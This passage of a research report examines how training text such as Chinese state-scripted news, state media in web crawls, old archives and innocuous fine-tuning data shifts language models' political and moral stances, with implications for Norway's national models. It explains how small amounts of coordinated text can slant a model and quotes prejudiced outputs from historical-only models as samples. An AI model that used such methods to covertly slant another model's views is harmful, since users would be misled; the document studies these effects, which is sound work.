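| General Chinese web pages | To the scripted articles by length | Yes, under the Communist Party |

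The two news arms contained 41,517 articles each, from 46 newspapers. The experiment then went as follows:

1. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each kind of text, using 64,000 examples of up to 512 tokens. They saved a version after every 6,400 examples.
2. They post-trained every saved version, and the original model, on the same 6,706 instructions, nearly all in English.
3. They asked each version 144 questions about China in Chinese. Most concerned its institutions and leaders.
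4. Another model, GPT-4o, compared each answer with the original model's answer and chose the one more favourable to China.

After 6,400 examples of scripted news, the retrained model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 per cent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if training had no effect. The examples contained at most 3.3 million tokens, about as much text as 30 novels. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but less so.

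The arm with unscripted news is the most useful for judging an archive. Chinese text tends to favour China more than English text does, and the web arm measures the effect of adding more Chinese text. News may also differ from other web pages because it is formal and often reports what officials did. The unscripted articles share those features, so the additional effect of the scripted articles probably comes from the scripting.

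The matching was approximate. The topic categories were as broad as "local politics", so a scripted article about a Party campaign could have been paired with a report on a town's roads. The researchers also dropped 6,034 scripted articles, about 13 per cent, because they could not match them. The state controls the newspapers that printed the unscripted articles too, so the gap between the two news arms measures the effect of scripting and leaves out most other effects of state control.

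### How strong the evidence is

If the 144 questions were independent, a result of 80 per cent would have a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points. They are not independent, because many share a template, such as whether a given institution is corrupt. If the correlation were as high as in the earlier example with 12 wordings per subject, the margin would be about 14 points, and the result would still be far above 50 per cent.

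The differences between the arms are smaller and therefore less certain, especially since the paper reports no repeated runs of the same recipe. But scripted news still had the largest effect when the researchers changed the training settings and when they repeated the experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B.

A win rate measures how often an answer was more favourable, but not by how much, so a slight change of tone in every answer could produce a high win rate. The researchers therefore also had GPT-4o judge whether each answer, on its own, reflected positively on China. Scripted news again had the largest effect.

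A simple quirk is also unlikely to explain the results. The questions included both whether a leader was good and whether the same leader was bad, so a greater tendency to say yes would have pushed the results in both directions. Answers about five other countries changed much less, which suggests that the model had not just become more complimentary in general.

The model had been trained on little Chinese, which is a bigger obstacle to applying the result elsewhere, because even a few million tokens were a substantial addition. Google's models are already fairly proficient in Norwegian, so the same amount of Norwegian text would probably change them less. However, the National Library uses much more text: the licensed newspapers in its Aurora corpus contain 6.4 billion words, while the whole Chinese run used at most 33 million tokens. Nobody knows whether the models' existing proficiency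 or the larger amount of text matters more.

Waight and colleagues also warn that they trained their model on the Chinese text last, and that more recent training tends to have more influence. Commercial developers usually mix news into the rest of pretraining, so national programmes that use continued pretraining are closer to the experiment in this respect. However, Norway's library mixes its newspapers with a larger amount of other text, which may weaken their effect.

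The effect of all three kinds of text also became smaller when the researchers translated the post-training instructions into Chinese. Norway's library post-trains its models in Norwegian, so the main Chinese result may overstate how much of the effect would remain in a finished Norwegian assistant.

### Effects in other languages

The model trained on scripted news also gave more favourable answers in languages that were not in the experiment's training data. The effect was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese and smaller in Korean, and there was some effect in English. Waight and colleagues attribute the pattern to shared tokens, since Japanese uses many Chinese characters.

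This suggests also testing Norwegian models in Danish. Written Danish is so similar to Bokmål that the two must share many tokens. If training on Norwegian newspapers changed a model's opinions about Norway, some of the change would probably appear when researchers asked the same questions in Danish. This test would not rule out better comprehension as the cause, because improved comprehension could also spread between the languages.

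### Asking commercial models in two languages

The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so they looked for indirect evidence. If Chinese state-coordinated news had influenced a model, they expected its answers about China to be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

In a preregistered test, researchers put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in Chinese and English. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing which was originally Chinese. The assistants chose the originally Chinese answer as more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time on 70 questions about China, and 52.8 per cent of the time on 191 questions about other subjects.

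The researchers repeated the test with language models as judges. GPT-3.5 was more favourable in Chinese on 72.6 per cent of comparisons about China, GPT-4o on 84.0 per cent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 68.8 per cent and its Claude Opus on 88.2 per cent. The larger model from each company had the larger difference. Correcting the judges' verdicts with a sample of human verdicts changed the results little.

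Results were similar for 952 real questions mentioning Xi or the Communist Party, taken from ChatGPT conversations and Chinese question-and-answer sites. The researchers also examined what people wanted from ChatGPT in 98 conversations about Chinese politics. Users asked it to write something, such as a school essay, in 46 of these conversations, and asked for information or an opinion in only 29. These figures support the earlier advice to test national models on ordinary writing.

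Differences in a model's answers between languages are weaker evidence about training text than the training experiment, because companies may post-train their models differently in each language, and Chinese web users may write more favourably about China without copying official text. Developers can also shape answers directly. DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company that must follow Chinese regulations, gave more favourable answers about China than GPT-4o on 99 per cent of the questions.

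The models in these tests are also old. The researchers collected the first answers in November 2023, and the paper then spent almost a year and a half in review, according to Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs*.

*Model Audit*, on the paper's companion website, repeats the test on nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. This time a panel of six models judged the answers. All nine models tested were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

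The new test leaves out questions that a model refused to answer in either language, while the original kept most of them. This removed 23.8 per cent of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The change stops refusals from counting as unfavourable answers, but it could hide a real political difference if a model refuses more often in one language.

Comparing a model's answers in two languages can also miss a slant that is present in both. The newer Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answer about China was judged more favourable than its English one only 59 per cent of the time, because its English answers were already very favourable. The researchers therefore used the method in *Cross-Model Audit* to rank every combination of model and language on a single scale for each country. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages. A Norwegian test that only compared languages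 would likewise miss a change that was equally large in Norwegian and English.

The team also repeated the phrase-completion test. *Memorization Evidence* reports that newer and larger models had memorised more of the official phrases. The replications show that the pattern has lasted, but they involved no new training, so they don't add evidence about its cause.

### The pattern across 37 countries

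Waight and colleagues then tested whether the pattern holds outside China. They chose 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its national language. For each country, they put about 134 questions on its leaders, institutions and political system to four models, in English and in the national language.

For countries with little press freedom, such as Turkmenistan and Vietnam, the models' answers tended to be more favourable to the country in its own language than in English. For the six countries with the freest media (Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Finland, Estonia and Lithuania), the two Claude models were about equally favourable in both languages, and OpenAI's models were somewhat less favourable in the national language. The researchers cite studies that found competition between media can increase demand for negative news.

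This result matters for Norway because it concerns the language of a country with a free press. The models had already been trained on Norwegian web text, which had not made them more favourable to Norwegian institutions than English text had. But the library's collection differs from the web, and approval of institutions is only one kind of value. Norwegian text could still affect a model's views on alcohol, religion or family life.

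The cross-country result is a correlation, as the researchers acknowledge. Countries with little press freedom also tend to be poorer and may have less text online. Their languages could also have conventions that make answers sound more respectful. To test for this effect of language, the researchers asked about the United States in the same languages. The pattern did not appear, so these languages do not make models more favourable to every country. Using Spanish instead of English as the comparison language gave similar results.

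Even if press control is the cause, it may not work mainly through scripted news. If critics stay silent or censors delete their articles, the text left for a model to learn from is more favourable to the government. The cross-country test cannot separate the effect of the text a government adds from the effect of the criticism it suppresses.

### How much state media web corpora contain

Developers usually take training text from across the web, so a broadcaster's articles may reach a model even if nobody supplies its archive. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. Their dataset, released in October 2026, contains 118 million state media articles in 114 languages, all from two open collections of web training text.

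Li and colleagues define state media broadly, including both newspapers that follow government orders and public broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC. They took each outlet's label from a database called State Media Monitor and reduced the labels to two categories, controlled and independent. The table gives the shares for some of the languages with the most state media.

| Language | Pages from state media | Share of those pages from controlled outlets |
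|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 6.4% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

The figure for Chinese is far lower, at 0.2 per cent. This is compatible with the 1.64 per cent in CulturaX because Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues counted matching text on any site. Most of their matches were outside the known government and news sites. Counting only an outlet's own pages can therefore greatly understate how much of its text a model is trained on.

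The Nynorsk figure complicates any test of a Norwegian broadcaster's archive. The pages presumably come mostly from NRK, so a model trained on ordinary Nynorsk web text has already learned from NRK's journalism. As with the newspapers, researchers would have to remove those pages and any copies of them from the comparison model's training data.

In English, state media made up between 0.2 and 0.6 per cent of the pages in each web crawl, but the share of those state media pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest rise mainly to independent outlets blocking web crawlers.

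That figure depends on using the 2025 labels for every year. In 2025 the database moved the United States' international broadcasters, including Voice of America, from independent to controlled. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share still rises from 33 to 82 per cent. An agreement that gives developers a public broadcaster's archive could therefore make web training text more varied, even if it did not change a model's national values.

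### Influence without training

State media can also affect a model's answers through retrieval, in which software finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. Li and colleagues tested this by asking four models 720 questions about which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. The models answered with no documents, with Wikipedia articles, or with state media articles.

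When the models were given articles from a country's state media, their answers moved towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest with articles in English, which governments often aim at foreign readers. Wikipedia articles increased agreement with Wikipedia's account in seven of eight settings. State media articles reduced agreement with that account in eight of 16 settings and increased it in two. When the models were given articles from all the countries that claimed a territory, their answers in different languages became more consistent with each other.

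The effect of retrieved documents can disappear once they are removed, because retrieval doesn't change the model's weights. Anyone testing whether archive training has changed a model should therefore switch off web and archive search. A library that wants a chatbot to reflect its collection could let the chatbot search it, and the chatbot could then also show users the sources.

### Would a library or public broadcaster have the same effect?

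Waight and colleagues hypothesize that an institution will influence models most when it produces a large amount of one kind of text, expresses its main ideas in consistent wording, and uses a language that is scarce in training data and largely confined to one country. These conditions are a useful way to compare scripted news with a heritage corpus.

Norway meets the condition on language, since Norwegian was among the 37 languages in the cross-country test, as were Swedish and Ukrainian. It probably meets the condition on volume too, given the licensed newspapers' share of Aurora, though nobody has published what share of the passages about a particular subject, such as Parliament or oil drilling, comes from those newspapers.

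The biggest difference between a library's texts and a propaganda department's is that the library's are worded less consistently. Norwegian newspapers support different parties, employ different writers and print letters from readers who disagree with them. The calculation below shows why this matters. Suppose that 1,000 training documents take a side on some policy. An archive supplies 300 of them, and the other 700 are split evenly between support and opposition.

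| The 300 archive documents | All documents in favour | All documents against | Stance of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted: 300 in favour | 650 | 350 | +0.30 |
| From a free press: 180 in favour, 120 against | 530 | 470 | +0.06 |

Both archives are the same size and lean the same way, but the scripted one moves the model's stance five times as far. The real difference could be larger, because models memorise repeated phrases more easily. The library removed duplicate paragraphs from its 2021 corpus, which would weaken that effect. In Aurora, however, it repeated all Nynorsk text ten times. This may help a model memorise individual articles, but it doesn't make the articles more consistent with each other.

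A heritage corpus should therefore change a model's answers most on subjects where the corpus's writers agree. For example, a hypothetical newspaper archive might be split over the wine monopoly but almost unanimous that Norway was right to leave its union with Sweden in 1905. Training on it might hardly affect a model's answers about the monopoly but make the model more certain that Norway was right to leave. Researchers could test this by calculating stance scores for many subjects before training, then checking whether the model's answers change most where the scores are close to −1 or 1.

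The official information in a national collection also has consistent wording. Waight and colleagues examined one example, childhood vaccination schedules in 59 countries. They asked three models, in each country's main language, at what age a child should receive a particular dose. Each model's most common answer was the age in the American schedule.

Where a country's schedule differed from the American one, the models were more likely to give the national answer if few people elsewhere spoke the language. The researchers estimate that GPT-4o would give the correct national age 8 per cent of the time for a country with 60 per cent of its language's speakers, and almost 17 per cent for one with 98 per cent. This fits the condition on language. It also shows that national text can have little influence when American text dominates, although the test concerned facts rather than values.

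The training experiment did not test text from a free press. The closest equivalent was the unscripted Chinese articles, which did make the model more favourable to the government. But the state controls the newspapers that published them, and a Norwegian archive contains much more criticism of those in power. This difference, together with the result for the freest countries, suggests that Norwegian journalism is unlikely to make a model more favourable to the Norwegian government. Its effect on other values is unknown.

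An institution's name doesn't reliably show whether its text is scripted. For example, Li and colleagues' dataset classifies all the Hungarian state media pages as coming from controlled outlets, so a Hungarian public broadcaster's archive could resemble the Chinese articles more than NRK's does.

Even a library in a free country may hold old scripted news. During the German occupation from 1940 to 1945, the authorities censored Norwegian newspapers and told editors what to print. Ukrainian publishers worked under Soviet censorship for decades, so it could affect a much larger part of any historical corpus used for a Ukrainian national model. Before training, libraries can look for signs of censorship by calculating stance scores separately for each period. If the scores for the censored years stand out, libraries can train one model with those years and another without them.

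## What models trained only on old texts show

Developers pretrain historical-only models solely on text from before a cutoff date. If archive text can shape a model's values, the effect should be easiest to see in these models, because archives supply all of their pretraining text. By comparison, newspapers and scanned books make up only about 15 per cent of Norway's Aurora corpus, which was added to a model that Google had already trained. But historical-only models are better evidence about the values of a period than about those of a nation, because their text differs from web text mainly in its age.

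### How developers keep later text out

| Model | Parameters | Pretraining text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and case law | 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens of English, 98% of it from Harvard Library books | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Several, from 1913 to 1946 |
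| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | More than 28,000 British texts | 1899 |
| Wieszcz-XIX | Three sizes, up to 0.35 billion | 6.7 billion tokens of Polish, mostly periodicals | 1918 |

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) write in *Introducing talkie* that they used texts only up to the end of 1930 because American copyright has expired on works up to that date. Mr. Chatterbox comes closest to a national library's own model, since its online description, quoted by Belshaw in *A Victorian-era LLM*, credits a dataset from the British Library. Ranke-4B is a family of models with different cutoff years, so researchers could compare them to see how attitudes in print changed. Its developers, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, write in *History LLMs* that such models reproduce the beliefs and moral judgements of their period more reliably than modern models prompted to do so, but they give no figures.

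Selecting texts by their catalogued publication date does not keep out all later text. Old books carry modern introductions and library stamps, and some catalogues date a journal by its first year. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found that an early version of TypewriterLM could describe the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They identified the Journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789, as the probable source. Talkie's developers filtered out documents containing phrases from after 1930, but the model can still give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations.

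The Polish project shows how much checking it takes to keep later text out of a corpus. For *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) searched for later vocabulary, publishers' notices and dates, and removed 3,733 documents (2.5 per cent of the text), including duplicates. The word "hitler" appeared in 331 documents before this step and in none afterwards. Kocur later found modern translations of older works still in the corpus, and estimates that later text makes up between 0.04 and 0.38 per cent of it.

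The most accurate software for transcribing scanned pages of old texts is built on modern AI models, and Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserts modern facts into the text. They therefore used older software, which makes more errors. In their experiments, a model trained on its raw output learned 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent.

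To test for leaks, Luo and colleagues asked several models about 1,744 historical events. On a lenient measure, the conversational version of talkie showed some knowledge of about 0.9 per cent of the events after its cutoff, and the better-scoring version of TypewriterLM about 0.6 per cent. But they showed some knowledge of only 53 and 20 per cent, respectively, of the events before their cutoffs, so the test may have missed some leaked facts because the models recall little in general. Luo and colleagues also warn that later social values may have leaked in, which are harder to detect than dates or names.

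Models trained only on old texts can produce false answers to questions about later events. When Kocur asked the largest Polish model when the Berlin Wall fell, it gave the year 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince. Such a model could produce an equally fluent but made-up opinion on the European Union, so researchers should ask only about matters that existed before the training cutoff.

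### Talkie's modern twin

Talkie's developers also trained a second model with the same architecture and the same amount of computing, but on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages. They released it "for controlled comparisons between vintage and modern models", according to talkie-lm's model page. In this paired comparison, all the training text changes, rather than a small part of it. If talkie's answers approve of something and the second model's answers do not, the difference can't come from the models' size or how long they trained.

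The difference between Talkie and its twin could still come from something other than the date of the text. Talkie's corpus consists of printed works and is full of scanning errors, while the twin's is mostly unedited web pages. A model trained on modern books and newspapers would help separate the effect of age from that of genre.

Levine and colleagues found that talkie did worse than the other model on standard tests, but leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models were similar in language understanding and numeracy. These results make it less likely that any differences in their answers to questions about values would be merely due to talkie's poor language comprehension.

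*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) comes somewhat closer to comparing models' attitudes. It is a benchmark of 866 questions based on 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. Each question specifies a viewpoint, such as that of an American fashion writer in the 1870s, or at least a date and a country. A model scored a point if it gave a genuine answer from the period a higher probability than any of several wrong ones.

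| Type of question | Talkie | Modern twin |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying missing text | 39.5% | 18.2% |
| Answering in a given form and from a given viewpoint | 24.9% | 13.6% |
| Knowledge and inference | 44.0% | 34.1% |

The second row is the most relevant to values. Talkie's score there is almost twice the twin's, but each question has three to seven wrong answers, so guessing would score about 13 to 25 per cent. Underwood and colleagues also point out that style strongly affects results for long answers. A model trained on web pages may reject a genuine answer from 1870 because its wording is old, whatever opinion it contains.

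A direct test of attitudes would need opposing endings in equally old-fashioned language. Researchers could give both base models an opening such as "To strike a disobedient child is" and compare the odds each model assigns to "justifiable" and "cruel", as in the wine monopoly test described earlier. Both models are public, so the test would need no new training.

### Talkie's moral verdicts

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, did ask talkie for moral verdicts, but they compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 instead of the twin. Their method was as follows:

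1. They selected 12 questions, eight from Gallup polls first held between 1936 and 1969 and four from the General Social Survey, an American survey whose relevant questions begin in 1972.
2. They turned each question into the start of a sentence. A 1936 question about married women's jobs became an unfinished sentence about a wife "taking a paying job when her husband can already support the household".
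3. They had each model complete the sentence with a one-word judgement and then give a reason, 25 times per question.
4. They took the verdict that each model gave most often as its position, and chose one completion to represent it.

The models gave opposite answers to ten of the 12 questions. Talkie called both the death penalty for murder and spanking a misbehaving child "justifiable". It called interracial marriage "unsuccessful", on the grounds that racial differences are hostile to harmony. Other questions covered contraception, abortion, euthanasia, same-sex relations and women in high political office.

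This is fairly strong evidence that a model trained on old text can express values very different from a modern chatbot's. It is weaker evidence about how many moral subjects they differ on, because the researchers chose contested ones and drew the four General Social Survey questions from a pool of those on which American opinion had changed most. The models might agree about honesty or gratitude.

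Using GPT-5.5 as the comparison also mixes the effects of training text and post-training. In 94 of 300 early attempts, GPT-5.5 commented on the question instead of taking a side, a reluctance typical of post-trained assistants. The researchers then restricted it to two possible verdicts. Yakura and colleagues themselves name talkie's twin as the closer comparison. It is also unclear which version of talkie gave the verdicts, because the paper describes the model as instruction-tuned in one place and as not instruction-tuned in another.

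The researchers then checked talkie's verdicts against the oldest available polls. Talkie matched the majority on five of the eight Gallup questions. A model choosing at random would have about a 36 per cent chance of matching at least five, so this result is weak evidence that talkie represents public opinion. It also doesn't show that talkie misrepresents the public of 1930, because the first of these polls took place six years after its training text ends and the last almost 40 years after.

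### How the prompt brings out prejudice

The Polish models show that a model's apparent values can depend strongly on the prompt. Kocur gave two of them the phrase "Kwestya żydowska w Galicyi" ("The Jewish question in Galicia"), in the spelling of the time. The 107-million-parameter model continued with an antisemitic stereotype of the period, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office. The 349-million-parameter model produced text in the style of a statistical report, with invented statistics. It put the number of foreign Jews in the province at 700,000 and, three lines later, the number of all Jews there at 82,000.

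After the neutral opening "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger model wrote an ordinary notice that an officer's widow had given birth to a son. The model was the same for both prompts, but the first named a subject on which newspapers of the period printed much hostile text, while the second opened thousands of harmless news items.

Two samples cannot show how often prejudice appears unprompted, so Kocur also generated 2,577 continuations from prompts taken from documents that mention no national, ethnic or religious group. Of these continuations, 320 (about 12 per cent) mentioned such a group. Kocur read 32 of the 320 and judged three (9 per cent) to be prejudiced, but with so few cases the true figure could be from about 3 to 24 per cent. Multiplying that range by the 12 per cent that mention a group gives between 0.4 and 3 prejudiced passages per 100 neutral prompts.

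Kocur also had five modern language models judge an earlier selection of 301 continuations by the same written criterion. The strictest labelled 39.9 per cent as prejudiced and the most lenient 6.3 per cent. If a national library used one of these judges to measure prejudice in a model before and after archive training, the choice of judge could affect the results more than the training did. Using the same judge both times would help, but human readers would still need to check a sample.

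### From printed text to people

The Ranke-4B project describes its models as able to act as "aggregate witnesses" to the textual culture of their era, according to the summary in SourceForge's *History LLMs*. Textual culture excludes most of what people said to each other and much of what they wrote, so this description is more careful than treating the models' answers as the opinions of people in the past, which developers and users are easily tempted to do.

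Surviving print, like any library's collection, over-represents people who had the schooling and connections to publish. When choosing texts for their benchmark, Underwood and colleagues looked for exceptions, such as a formerly enslaved man's autobiography, works by women, and English-language books printed in Bombay and Tokyo. They concede that the benchmark still mainly reflects the experience of an elite, and that a model meant to represent ordinary people in 1850 would need a different test.

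The corpora are limited further by what libraries have scanned. In the Polish corpus, 79 per cent of the text comes from the Jagiellonian Digital Library. Among the scanned documents, 62 per cent were published in Austria-Hungary, mostly in Kraków and Lwów, and 23 per cent in the Russian Empire. The best collection of the period's press, at the Polish National Library, is missing because its text service denied access when Kocur gathered the corpus in the summer of 2026. A model's output may therefore reflect the outlook of Kraków's newspapers, even if it seems to represent nineteenth-century Poland as a whole.

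People do draw conclusions about the past from such a model. Yakura and colleagues had 240 British and American adults rate how much people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest and good, on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants then predicted and discussed the verdicts of either talkie or GPT-5.5. After about 20 minutes with talkie, their average rating of people in the past fell from 5.49 to 4.66, compared with a fall from 5.54 to 5.39 after using GPT-5.5. The participants knew that talkie was an AI model trained on old text, and some may have been reminded of attitudes they already associated with the period. Even so, using talkie changed their view of people who may never have held the views in its answers.

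A national model could have the same effect in the present. If a ministry announces that a chatbot reflects Norwegian values, users may take its answers as evidence of what other Norwegians think.

### Can a model speak from a particular standpoint?

An archive contains many standpoints, and they can be far apart. One question in *Chronologic* is how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in British India. The prompt asks for the view of Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922, who credited Indians themselves. One of the wrong answers, from a colonial government report of 1882, credits Macaulay. Both texts are old enough for a model like talkie to have learned from them. A model that mixed the two views, or always repeated the more common one, would sound old but still misrepresent Basu.

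Underwood and colleagues tested this ability by having models write their own answers. Another model compared each answer with genuine passages and wrong ones, and the researchers converted the results to a scale on which a genuine passage averages 90. The scores below are for questions that require a model to write in a given context, including lines for fictional characters.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
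| Talkie, base model | 12.6 |
| Talkie, conversational version | 32.9 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5.4, given the wrong context | 54.3 |
| GPT-5.6 | 71.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.4 |

The GPT-5 and GPT-6 models did much better than talkie, but the older GPT-4o did worse than talkie's conversational version. By the researchers' own conversion, the gap between GPT-5.6 and talkie means that human readers would prefer GPT-5.6's answer about 70 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4's score fell when it received the wrong context, which shows that it was adapting its answers to the author and date rather than just writing generic old prose.

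However, these scores measure cultural knowledge rather than values. GPT-5.6 can write like a colonial official on request and then give a modern answer to the next question. A government that wants a chatbot to explain the nation's past opinions may therefore do better with one of the latest large models than with a model trained only on the archive.

The latest models also tend to caricature the past. They overuse "thee" and "thou" in nineteenth-century dialogue and make women exaggeratedly pious. A model asked to answer "as a Norwegian" could produce similar clichés, and raters who believe the same clichés might mistake them for national character.

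### How modern values return in post-training

Developers have to post-train a historical-only model before anyone can hold a conversation with it. Ordinary instruction data would bring in modern knowledge and manners. Talkie's developers therefore made their first examples from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. That was not enough to produce a good conversational partner, and they then brought in modern models:

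1. Talkie wrote answers to newly generated prompts, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged them.
2. Training made the answers that Claude preferred more likely. Claude's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.
3. The developers trained talkie further on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6.

Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this inevitably makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period. After the second step, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters answered in numbered lists, like a modern website. Nobody had asked for the lists, and attitudes could change in the same way. If Claude tends to rate tolerant answers as more helpful than intolerant ones, talkie will learn to give tolerant answers, even though the developers asked Claude to judge only how well talkie followed instructions.

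Participants in the *Time Machine Experiments* often noticed that talkie endorsed equality in general but not when they asked about particular groups. Many writers before 1931 were inconsistent in the same way, so the old text may explain this pattern. But Claude's influence could also have added general statements about equality to older judgements. Testing the base model and the conversational version on the same questions could show which explanation is better.

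Luo and colleagues used a stricter method for TypewriterLM. Every word in an example answer had to appear in a passage from before 1914 or on a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". In a comparison on 376 suitable prompts, one version of TypewriterLM beat a model trained on freely written modern answers 46.5 per cent of the time, so the restriction lowered quality only a little.

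Modern models still have some influence under this method. Claude wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, which human reviewers then checked, and a modern judge chose which answers to keep. If a judge usually kept kindly passages about servants over contemptuous ones, the training set would have a larger share of kindly passages than the archive, even though every word in it was from before 1914.

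A national library faces the same difficulty when it uses a foreign model to post-train its own. Even if the answers are in perfect Norwegian and draw on Norwegian sources, an American model's preferences may determine which ones the national model learns from. Libraries could check for this by comparing stance scores for the examples the American model kept and those it rejected.

### From the whole corpus to a small share

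Models trained only on old texts can express very different values from models trained on modern text. In a national model, the archive is only part of the training data, so its effect should be smaller. How much smaller depends on the archive's share of the data and on how the question put to the model is worded.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 training passages take a side on spanking children. Old print supplies 150 of them, of which 90 per cent approve, and the modern web supplies 850, of which 20 per cent approve. If the model simply reflected this mix, it would approve 30.5 per cent of the time. But a model can use a prompt's style to infer what kind of text it is continuing, and then draw mainly on similar passages.

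| Wording of the question | Similar old passages | Similar web passages | Predicted approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any (simple mixing) | 150 | 850 | 30.5% |
| Today's language | 10 | 800 | 20.9% |
| Language of the 1890s | 140 | 50 | 71.6% |

Without the archive, approval would be 20 per cent. So a user who asks in modern language would see almost no effect, but one who quotes an old newspaper might get a very different answer.

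Kocur's spelling tests suggest that real models respond to style in this way. Two modern Polish models used a modern spelling in at least 96 per cent of cases, even when the prompt introduced the text as an excerpt from a 1905 newspaper. When Kocur put four genuine old passages before the prompt, the figure fell to 45 per cent for one model and 77 per cent for the other. Spelling is not a value, but if old text in a prompt can bring out old spelling, it may also bring out old opinions. Even a small fine-tuning set with old vocabulary might have the same effect.

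For a library, the main risk may therefore come from prompts that contain old language, such as a request to summarise a letter from 1890 or continue a historical story. Tests of a national model should include such prompts as well as modern questions. Scanned books supply only 1.7 per cent of the words in Aurora. If they influence answers in proportion to that share, even a difference of 70 percentage points between old and modern text would shift an answer by only about 1.2 points. Prompts in old Norwegian could reveal a larger effect.

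Researchers could also use talkie and its twin to measure the effect of an archive's share of the training data. They could train a third model of the same design on 15 per cent old text and 85 per cent web text, then check whether its answers lie 15 per cent of the way from the twin's to talkie's. By the rule of thumb used earlier, training each model of this size takes about 2 × 10²² operations, roughly as many as all nine runs of the Norwegian experiment proposed above. Smaller models would make it practical to test several shares, with both old and modern wording.

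## Whether a small share of archive text can change a model, and whether later training removes it

National programmes rarely train a model on archive text alone. Licensed newspapers supplied 13.5 per cent of the words in Aurora, the mixture used to train Borealis 2. Any effect they had on the model would have to be detectable despite the influence of the other text in Aurora and Google's earlier training, and then remain after the library's post-training.

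The newspapers' share is far smaller when Google's training text is included. By the rule of thumb used earlier, NbAiLab's compute estimate for the largest Gemma 3 model implies 13 to 14 trillion training tokens. If Google used about as much text for Gemma 4, the newspapers' share, about 12 billion tokens, is roughly 0.1 per cent of Borealis 2's total training text. Nobody has measured how a heritage corpus affects a model's values at either share, so the evidence has to come from other kinds of text.

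### How a narrow set of examples can spread

Suppose a developer trains a model on economists' answers that all favour free markets. The model could learn to predict each answer separately. It could also become more likely to write like someone who would give all of them, since pretraining has taught it which opinions tend to occur together. The second change would also affect its answers on subjects the examples did not cover.

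Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They had Anthropic's Claude answer 200 technical economics questions, such as what determines the best tax base, from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced point of view. The answers were dry and factually defensible, and mentioned no parties or politicians. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers, then asked the copies about ten other subjects, including criminal justice, health and cultural taste. A GPT-4.1 judge rated every answer from 0 (right-leaning) to 1 (left-leaning).

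The original model averaged 0.58. The left-trained copy moved about 0.20 to the left, and the right-trained copy moved about as far to the right. Three other judges, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o, gave almost the same ratings, and a multiple-choice version of the test that used no judge showed the same pattern.

Even training on answers about music shifted the model's political answers. One copy of the model was trained on 100 short answers that preferred, for example, country music to hip-hop. On a German voting-advice test, it agreed most with the AfD, the rightmost party in the Bundestag, at 89 per cent. The original model agreed most with the Greens, at 86 per cent.

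The rightward shift from the economics answers is harder to interpret, because the copy trained on balanced answers also ended up to the right of the original. When Graham and colleagues repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma 3, the balanced answers moved the model 0.06 to the right and the right-leaning ones only 0.04, while the left-leaning ones moved it 0.09 to the left. Academic economics of any kind may therefore push these models to the right. A balanced archive could likewise move a model that doesn't start out balanced. The Gemma result is more relevant to Norway, because the first Borealis models start from Gemma 3. Its shifts were much smaller than GPT-4.1's, which a different training method may partly explain.

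Human-written text also shifted GPT-4.1's political leaning. Fine-tuning it on 147 questions and answers published by right-leaning American think tanks moved it 0.07 to the right, and fine-tuning it on 92 from left-leaning ones moved it 0.11 to the left. This text was openly political and overlapped with some of the test subjects, so these results are weaker evidence that such shifts spread to unrelated topics.

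*Weird Generalization* (Betley and colleagues, 2025), which Graham and colleagues cite as a precedent, reports the most suggestive result for a library with many old books. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on archaic bird names, and it took on a nineteenth-century persona. The names express no opinion, but they are a clue to when a text was written, and the model seems to have generalised from the period. That clue would be much weaker in a mixed corpus, because most of the other text would point to the present.

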